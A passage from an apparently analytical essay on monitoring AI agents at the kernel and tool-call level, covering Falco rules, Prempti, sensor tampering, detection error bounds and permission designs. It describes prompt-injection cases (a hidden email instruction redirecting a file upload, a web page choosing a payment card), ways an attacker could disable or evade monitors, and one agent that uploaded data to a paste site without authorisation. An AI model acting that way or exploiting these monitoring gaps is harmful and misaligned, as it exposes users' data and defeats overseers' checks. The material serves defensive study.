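The rule would also fire if Ana asked the agent to upload her code with `git push` over SSH, because the `ssh` program opens the same key to log in. An operator could add an exception for processes named `ssh`, but then an attacker could give a malicious program that name. Checking the program's full path would be safer, as long as the attacker can't replace the file at that path.

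A rule about memory access could have detected the third step of the `changed-files` payload. *tj-actions/changed-files with Falco Actions* (Chierici, 2025) describes a version of Falco for build jobs with a rule that flags any process opening a path that starts with `/proc/` and ends with `/mem`, unless the process is reading its own memory. The rule flagged the payload when Chierici ran it in April 2025, but this was a demonstration after the attack by Sysdig, the company that created Falco. The rule doesn't depend on where the script came from, so it should also work if the attacker avoids the download. Debuggers also read other processes' memory, so the rule could cause false alarms in jobs that use them.

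### Rules for real coding agents

Real agents are harder to identify than `codeagent`. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, recorded three for Sysdig. Claude Code ran as a program bundled with Bun, a JavaScript runtime, and OpenAI's Codex CLI had its own executable. Gemini CLI ran as a script in the shared Node interpreter, so a rule based only on Node would also match unrelated software. To identify the agents, the researchers had to combine installation paths with process ancestry.

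Their rules cover four kinds of event:

- someone installs an agent;
- an agent reads a sensitive file;
- a process outside the agent opens the agent's settings folder, which holds its access tokens;
- someone starts an agent with an option that turns off its safety controls.

The last rule can raise an alert before the agent has done anything. The rule about settings folders would catch a program stealing an agent's token, but it could also flag backup software that reads the whole home folder. Hernández and Lo Prete say they tuned the rules on production workloads and added a system for exceptions, but they don't report how many alerts remained or how many were false.

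They also consider behavioural profiling of agents promising but still an "ongoing challenge".

### Checking what the agent declares

Falco reports that a key file was opened only after the kernel has opened it. In May 2026, Falco's developers introduced Prempti, an experimental tool that checks an agent's tool calls and can block an action before it happens. According to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, a hook in the agent's software pauses each tool call and sends its details to Falco. Falco compares them with rules and returns a verdict of allow, deny, or ask the user. If a call is denied, the agent gets an explanation. Operators can begin in a mode that only logs the verdicts.

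One sample rule denies shell commands containing text such as `| bash`, because attackers often download a script and pass it directly to a shell. The default rules also deny access to `~/.ssh/` and other sensitive folders.

The difference from kernel monitoring is clearest when an agent reads the same private key in three ways:

| How the agent reads the key | What Prempti can check beforehand | What Falco's kernel sensor can record |
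|---|---|---|
| With its file-reading tool | The key's path | The agent opening the key |
| By running `cat` on the key | A command that contains the key's path | `cat` opening the key |
| By running `python3 check.py`, which opens the key | A command that doesn't mention the key | Python opening the key |

In the third case, Prempti would have no obvious basis for blocking the command. CNCF says the tool checks the calls an agent declares, not the system calls that follow, and gives the example of an agent that compiles and runs a malicious program. Prempti would receive the compiler command and `./main`, but no information about what `main` did once it ran. CNCF recommends Falco's kernel sensor for monitoring that activity.

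Prempti runs on macOS and Windows as well as Linux, and it doesn't need root. Using both tools would make sense on Linux, where Prempti could block the obvious cases and the kernel sensor could record the rest. But CNCF doesn't report how often Prempti interrupts harmless work.

### About seven processes per logged action

Sysdig's AI Defense product combines agents' own logs with kernel-level records. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, the company says that for every action an agent logs, about seven processes carrying it out are visible at the kernel level.

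This figure comes from a vendor, Sysdig, which announced it without describing which agents or tasks it measured, how many sessions it used, or what it counted as one action. The figure also can't apply to every action, since running `cat` may take one or two processes, while compiling a large project can take thousands.

Two other measurements give it context, although neither tests it. In a session that Hernández and Lo Prete recorded, an agent ran five commands in ten seconds and the kernel recorded 64 `execve` events, or about 13 per command. In King and colleagues' corpus, the median session had only 7 `execve` calls. Calls to `execve` aren't the same as processes, but the gap suggests that the ratio depends heavily on the task.

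Even if the average is right, it doesn't measure how well the product detects attacks. Loris Degioanni, Sysdig's chief technology officer, argues that a disagreement between what an agent reports and what it does is itself a detection. Such a disagreement would be a strong clue if an agent reported reading one file and the kernel recorded it reading another. But if a typical logged action involves seven processes, the log normally leaves out some activity, and a monitor has to distinguish a misleading report from an ordinary summary.

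### Alert volume and lost events

None of these accounts from StepSecurity, Sysdig and CNCF reports how many alerts arrive each day, how many are false, or how many events the sensor loses. Operators would need these figures to plan for alerts. The clearest warning for them is that Falco's default rules fired in every Claude Code session in King and colleagues' research corpus.

Even a very low false-alarm rate could burden a security team. An agent that kept up the pace of Hernández and Lo Prete's session would produce 23,040 `execve` events an hour. If a company's developers ran agents for a combined 400 hours a day, and its rules wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of these events, the security team would get about 92 false alerts a day. Agents spend much of their time waiting for their models, so the real number of `execve` events would probably be lower, but file and network events would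 add to the total.

A team can reduce the number of alerts by grouping those from the same session or by starting with a few specific rules. AI Defense policies only issue alerts at first, and customers can switch to blocking later. The announcement doesn't include the number of alerts during that first period, which would be valuable evidence.

Lost events are harder to notice than false alerts. If a program fills the sensor's buffer faster than the monitor empties it, some records are lost. This is most likely during bursts of activity such as a large build, and an attacker could cause one deliberately. An operator could measure the loss by opening a known number of marked files during a build and counting how many appear in the log.

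### Keeping the sensor honest

This monitoring depends on the sensor still doing what its operator installed it to do. In July 2026, MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, released a framework for checking this continuously. The framework uses remote attestation, in which a computer sends evidence about its own state for another computer to verify (Fuhriman, *MITRE's New Framework*, 2026). Its three layers cover, in order, the hardware, the software that should be running, and whether the running system still matches what the operator verified when it started.

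eBPF sensors belong in the third layer. The kernel's verifier checks an eBPF program only when it loads, and a digital signature covers only the file on disk. According to Fuhriman, an attacker with root access, a kernel exploit or a misused privileged container can change the program in memory afterwards. For example, the attacker could redirect the point where it attaches, or replace the tables in which it keeps data. The monitor might then appear healthy while recording nothing useful. Fuhriman says his company's testers have found systems where malicious activity went undetected because someone had silently disabled the program that logged system calls.

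He doesn't report how often this happens, and he has a commercial interest because his company, Invary, helped develop the framework and sells this kind of verification. But the concern is well founded. The `changed-files` payload already ran its Python script as root, so the attacker could have tried to disable a monitor on the build machine before stealing anything. Sharma's workflow for reproducing the attack sets an option called `disable-sudo`, which is meant to remove the job's root access.

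Sysdig says AI Defense keeps a record at the kernel that a rogue agent can't tamper with. That claim is harder to believe if the agent can become root. Prempti is more exposed because it runs in the same user account as the agent. A program that the agent starts could try to stop Prempti's service or edit its rules, and Prempti's checks on tool calls don't cover those actions.

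## Attacks that use only permitted operations

Even a sensor that nobody has tampered with and that loses no events can miss an attack, because a harmful action and a legitimate one can leave the same record. Take a hypothetical support agent that reads its user's email and the company's customer files, and can send files to a ticketing service that the company has approved. On Monday, Ana asks the agent to go through her inbox and attach customer 1042's file to an open ticket. On Tuesday, she asks only for a summary of her inbox, but one email contains a hidden instruction to attach the same file to a ticket that an attacker opened. A simplified trace of either run is:

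```
openat("/srv/mail/ana/inbox", O_RDONLY)
openat("/srv/customers/1042.json", O_RDONLY)
connect(ticketing service, port 443)
sendto(6,214 bytes)
```

The agent encrypts the ticket number along with the rest of the request, so the trace doesn't contain it. The trace is the same on both days, and every operation in it is permitted.

### The lowest possible error rate

A sensor records a trace T(r) from each run r, and a detector D receives only this trace. If T(Monday) = T(Tuesday), D must treat the two runs alike. This holds whether D is a fixed rule, a neural network or a large language model, and more training data doesn't change it.

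A detector could also decide at random. Suppose a fraction p of the runs with this trace are harmful, and the detector blocks each run with probability q. It makes an error when it blocks a harmless run or allows a harmful one:

error = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = p + (1 − 2p)q

This error rate is linear in q, so it is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1. Never blocking (q = 0) gives an error rate of p and always blocking (q = 1) gives 1 − p, so the lowest possible error rate is min(p, 1 − p). Recall and the false-positive rate both equal q, so the AUROC for these runs is 0.5.

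If one upload in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that allows every upload has an error rate of only 0.1 percent but misses every attack. Blocking every upload stops the attacks, but also stops 999 legitimate uploads for each one. Blocking a random tenth catches a tenth of the attacks, with the same ratio of legitimate uploads blocked to attacks caught. Blocking everything is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more harm than 999 wrongful refusals. That might be true of a command that erases a production database, but probably not of a support ticket.

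No two real traces have exactly the same timing, but differences in timing or process numbers help a detector tell attacks from normal runs only if they are more common in one than in the other. Research on sequence detectors has also shown that attackers can sometimes make an attack imitate a program's normal calls.

Matching traces are the worst case, and nobody has measured how often harmful and harmless runs produce them in real use. In King and colleagues' corpus, detectors told many harmful and harmless sessions apart, even though the median sessions of the two kinds matched on the main kernel features.

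*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) makes a similar argument about an agent's actions in general. It defines an action's context as the user's prompt, the agent's earlier actions, its memory, the state of its environment, the sources it has authenticated, and the permissions between sources. Identical actions can have different contexts, and a defence that checks only the action can't tell them apart. A system-call trace covers some of the earlier actions and part of the environment, but not the prompt, which is where Monday and Tuesday differ.

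### How harmful and harmless runs come to match

An attacker can do harm using programs that are already installed, such as `curl`, PowerShell or Python, which security researchers call living off the land. Tan and colleagues describe the resulting process and network records as indistinguishable from normal administration. This is slightly too strong, since in one of their own scenarios process lineage gave investigators useful clues. But lineage is less useful with an agent that routinely starts `curl` and Python as part of its work.

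An agent can also misuse permitted operations without an attacker. Bühler and colleagues cite an agent that had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public paste site, without authorisation, to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. A list of approved destinations could have stopped the upload only if it excluded the paste site.

Harmful content can travel through an allowed channel. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) studies browser agents that follow instructions in a web page and approve an application's request for access to the user's account. The agent loads the service's genuine consent form and submits it. At the system-call boundary, this could look like any other form sent to a website the user visits every day.

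Some attacks cause harm without making any distinctive system call. Examples include the attack classes without a signature that King and colleagues describe, and malicious edits to permitted files, which Tether can't distinguish from legitimate ones. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that reads a malicious document and saves a false note that Alice has temporary administrator rights to every database. Saving this note takes the same system calls as saving a true one, and the agent acts on it days later.

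Finally, the harmful activity may be outside the sensor's coverage. Once a browser agent has approved an application's access, the attacker can read the account from another computer, which produces no system calls on the user's machine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that passes through several agents. A user asks one agent to summarise invoices, and a message in the inbox requests a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without passing on its own read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and can't detect that a message prompted the payment.

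A better-placed sensor can close some gaps in coverage, which isn't true of the other three problems. A monitor can also block operations it can't record. Tether, by Sistla and colleagues, blocks `io_uring` and shared memory instead of tracing them, so programs that depend on either one won't run.

### What a monitor can enforce from a single run

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which policies a monitor can enforce by observing a program's steps and stopping the program before a violation. Such a monitor can use only what it has observed of the current run, not the program's future steps or other runs the program could have produced.

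Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Whether a run breaks a safety property depends on that run alone. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps, and no later step can undo it. Access control is a safety property, because the monitor can stop a program as soon as it attempts a forbidden operation.

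A rule against leaking information doesn't fit. Consider two hypothetical programs that read a secret bit and then send a bit to a server:

| Program | Sends if the secret is 0 | Sends if the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Copying | 0 | 1 |

When the secret is 1, both programs read 1 and send 1. Only the copying program has leaked the secret, because it would have sent 0 if the secret had been 0, while the constant program would still have sent 1. A monitor of the single run can't observe this difference. An analyst with the source code could work it out, but Schneider's result doesn't cover such analysis.

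A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as one that forbids a program to send anything after it has read a file. Schneider represents this rule as a machine with two states:

| State | The program reads a file | The program sends a message |
|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and move to "file read" | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Stop the program |

This rule is a safety property, because a read followed by a send is a violation no matter what comes next. It stops the copying program without requiring the monitor to determine whether information flowed. But it also stops the constant program, which leaks nothing. Schneider warns that stricter rules can have significant drawbacks of this kind, and gives the extreme example of a policy that forbids every run.

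Labels such as Tether's refine this rule by restricting sending only after the program has read a sensitive file. This blocks harmless work less often but still stops some programs that would not have leaked anything.

The guarantee also depends on recognising every way to read or send. Schneider notes that some ways of sending messages may be buried deep inside a program, and that the rule must include all of them. The guarantee therefore does not cover reads or sends that the sensor misses.

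A monitor can't enforce some safety properties because it can't prevent the step that violates them. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource, since a monitor can't stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues extend the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A monitor on an agent's machine can block a request, but it can't control what the remote service does after receiving one.

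### Three versions of the attack

The identical-trace argument applies to any record the detector receives, so a remedy has to add information or remove the agent's ability to act. The table below applies four remedies to three versions of Ana's case. In the unrequested upload, she asked only for a summary. In the changed ticket, she asked for an upload, but an email made the agent use the attacker's ticket number. In the forged address, she asked the agent to update a customer's address from an email and forward the file, but the email was fake.

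| Remedy | Unrequested upload | Changed ticket | Forged address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the action with the user's request | Stops it | Stops it only if Ana named the ticket | Misses it |
| Inspect the message's content | Stops it if the monitor can look up who owns the ticket | Same | Misses it |
| Refuse uploads after the agent reads untrusted email | Stops it, along with requested uploads | Same | Stops it, along with genuine changes of address |
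| Issue permissions for each task | Stops it if the task includes no uploads | Stops it only if the permission names the ticket | Misses it |

### Comparing the action with the user's request

The most direct way to distinguish Monday from Tuesday is to check the user's request. *AIRGuard* (2026) calls the underlying failure authority confusion, in which an agent treats attacker-influenced text as sufficient reason to act. The paper argues that a monitor should check whether the task and the policy justify an action's effects. A plausible instruction, or a valid email address that appears in a document, is not sufficient justification.

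However, something has to interpret the request, usually another language model with the weaknesses described earlier. Vague requests also give it little information about what the user wants. If Ana writes "deal with these emails", what the agent should do depends partly on what the emails contain, and almost any upload could be part of the task.

An outsider can also control an important detail of an action that serves the user's task. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to order ingredients for dinner, and the recipe's web page contains an instruction to use the payment card ending in 9876. The user wanted the purchase, but the choice of card should not come from the website.

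Siu and colleagues treat this as a violation, but their formal definition would allow it. The definition requires every action to serve the task, and requires the instruction to come from an authenticated source unless the action serves the task. Any action that meets the first requirement is therefore exempt from the second, so the source requirement has no effect. A monitor that follows their example rather than their definition would have to check where each important argument came from, as well as the purpose of the action.

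### Inspecting the message

A monitor could read the ticket number in the decrypted request and perhaps look up the ticket's owner. It could also search the request for protected data. The obvious drawbacks are the loss of privacy described earlier and the work of decrypting the traffic.

Simple pattern searches can also block legitimate work. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tested a filter that searches for listed patterns. It flagged none of the harmless dialogues with a shopping or airline assistant but 98 to 100 percent of those with a finance assistant, because legitimate financial requests contain the kind of data the filter blocks. The paper's own monitor, which checks what data the agent passes to its tools, raised no false alarms in the same dialogues. Each test had only 50 dialogues, so the true false-positive rate could still be several percent.

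Pattern searches miss information that an agent rewords. If a record gives a salary of 84,000 a year, a search for that number won't find "seven thousand a month". *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes using a language model to compare the outgoing text with the protected records and answer only "safe" or "blocked". This should recognise more rewordings, but the model has to read the protected records, so one more system has access to them.

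Filters can also check an agent's inputs. Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, in which a detector of injected prompts reduced the success rate of attacks by 86 percent. But the agent completed only 41.5 percent of harmless tasks with the detector, down from 69.0 percent without it.

Inspecting an outgoing message can't reveal an attack if a legitimate message would have had the same text and recipient. For example, an injected email might make the agent attach the file to the company's own ticket, where a contractor who shouldn't have access could read it, but Ana might have sent an identical message on purpose.

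### Labelling the data

Labels that a monitor calculates from the trace can't reduce its error below the bound. If the Monday and Tuesday runs start with the same labels and produce the same trace, they end with the same labels. Labels can still help the monitor apply a stricter rule consistently over many steps. They can also add information if someone sets them at the start, for example by marking the customer file as sensitive or the inbox as untrusted.

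In Ana's case, a policy based on a confidentiality label must make one of the two errors. It allows both uploads if customer data may go to the ticketing service, and blocks both if not. A label for untrusted sources would catch Tuesday's upload because the agent had read the inbox, but it would also catch Monday's for the same reason.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that it is also difficult to decide what to label inside the model's context. A monitor could label each web page's text by its source, but the model may combine several sources in one sentence. The paper recommends using labels in addition to narrow permissions, not instead of them.

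Error rates can be high for both missed attacks and false alarms. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared its own tracking system, NeuroTaint, with an earlier one called FIDES. The table shows how many scenarios of each kind the systems flagged.

| Scenario | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Information influenced the agent's choice of action (should flag) | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Information did not reach the output (should not flag) | 1 of 140 | 94 of 140 |
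| Several sources covered overlapping topics (should not flag) | 14 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

NeuroTaint did much better on the two larger groups. But it wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios with overlapping topics, so it may report a flow of information where there is only a shared subject. An agent that reads ten emails about the same customer could trigger that error often.

Dividing work among more agents can reduce label creep, because each agent sees less of the sensitive data. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* finds, however, that the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. If every agent can communicate with every other, 10 agents have 45 pairs to monitor and 20 have 190.

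A system can recover some of the lost usefulness by helping a blocked agent find another way to finish its task. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that gives agents plans for recovering from a refusal, and reports no successful attacks in 720 runs while agents completed 64.2 to 76.7 percent of tasks. The runs repeat 24 tasks with different models, prompts and random seeds, so they are much weaker evidence than 720 different attacks. On another benchmark, the agent completed only 35.0 percent of its tasks without the recovery plans, but attacks still never succeeded. This suggests that the plans help agents finish tasks and that the security comes from the blocking.

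### Narrowing the permissions

The confused deputy, introduced earlier with GoLeash, takes its name from a case that *The Agent Clicks Approve* retells. A compiler had permission to write to a billing file and let its users choose the name of the output file. A user without access to the billing file could name it as the output, and the compiler would overwrite it. Capability systems prevent this by combining the name of an object with the right to use it. To name the billing file as the output, the user would have to give the compiler a capability for that file, which the user doesn't have.

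Giving an agent only its user's rights solves a similar problem. In one of Siu and colleagues' examples, an employee who can't open the salary database asks an agent with access to it for the data. If the agent had only the employee's rights, it would be refused access. But this limit wouldn't help Ana, because she is allowed to send customer 1042's file to the ticketing service.

Her agent would need permissions specific to the task. On Monday, it could receive a token to attach file 1042 to one particular ticket, once. On Tuesday, it would receive no upload token. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested tokens like this together with signatures on the content the agent reads. Across four models and three kinds of attack, with 150 trials of each combination, no unauthorised action went through. At least 99.3 percent of legitimate deletions with a valid token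 succeeded. The trials used a simulated service and tokens issued in advance, so they don't test whether a real system would issue the right ones.

The paper also identifies limits to this protection. A trusted component may sign a document that an attacker wrote, since a signature proves only who signed it. The tokens still block the attacker's action unless that component can also issue tokens or the action doesn't require one. If Ana asks the agent to "deal with these emails", whoever issues the tokens has to decide which uploads she meant. Comparing actions with a vague request is hard because it requires the same judgement.

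The system could instead ask Ana before each upload. Her answer would supply the fact missing from the trace, provided the agent couldn't answer for her. But if one upload in 1,000 is harmful, she would answer 999 unnecessary questions for each attack and might stop reading them. And if the email had fooled her too, she would approve the forged address.
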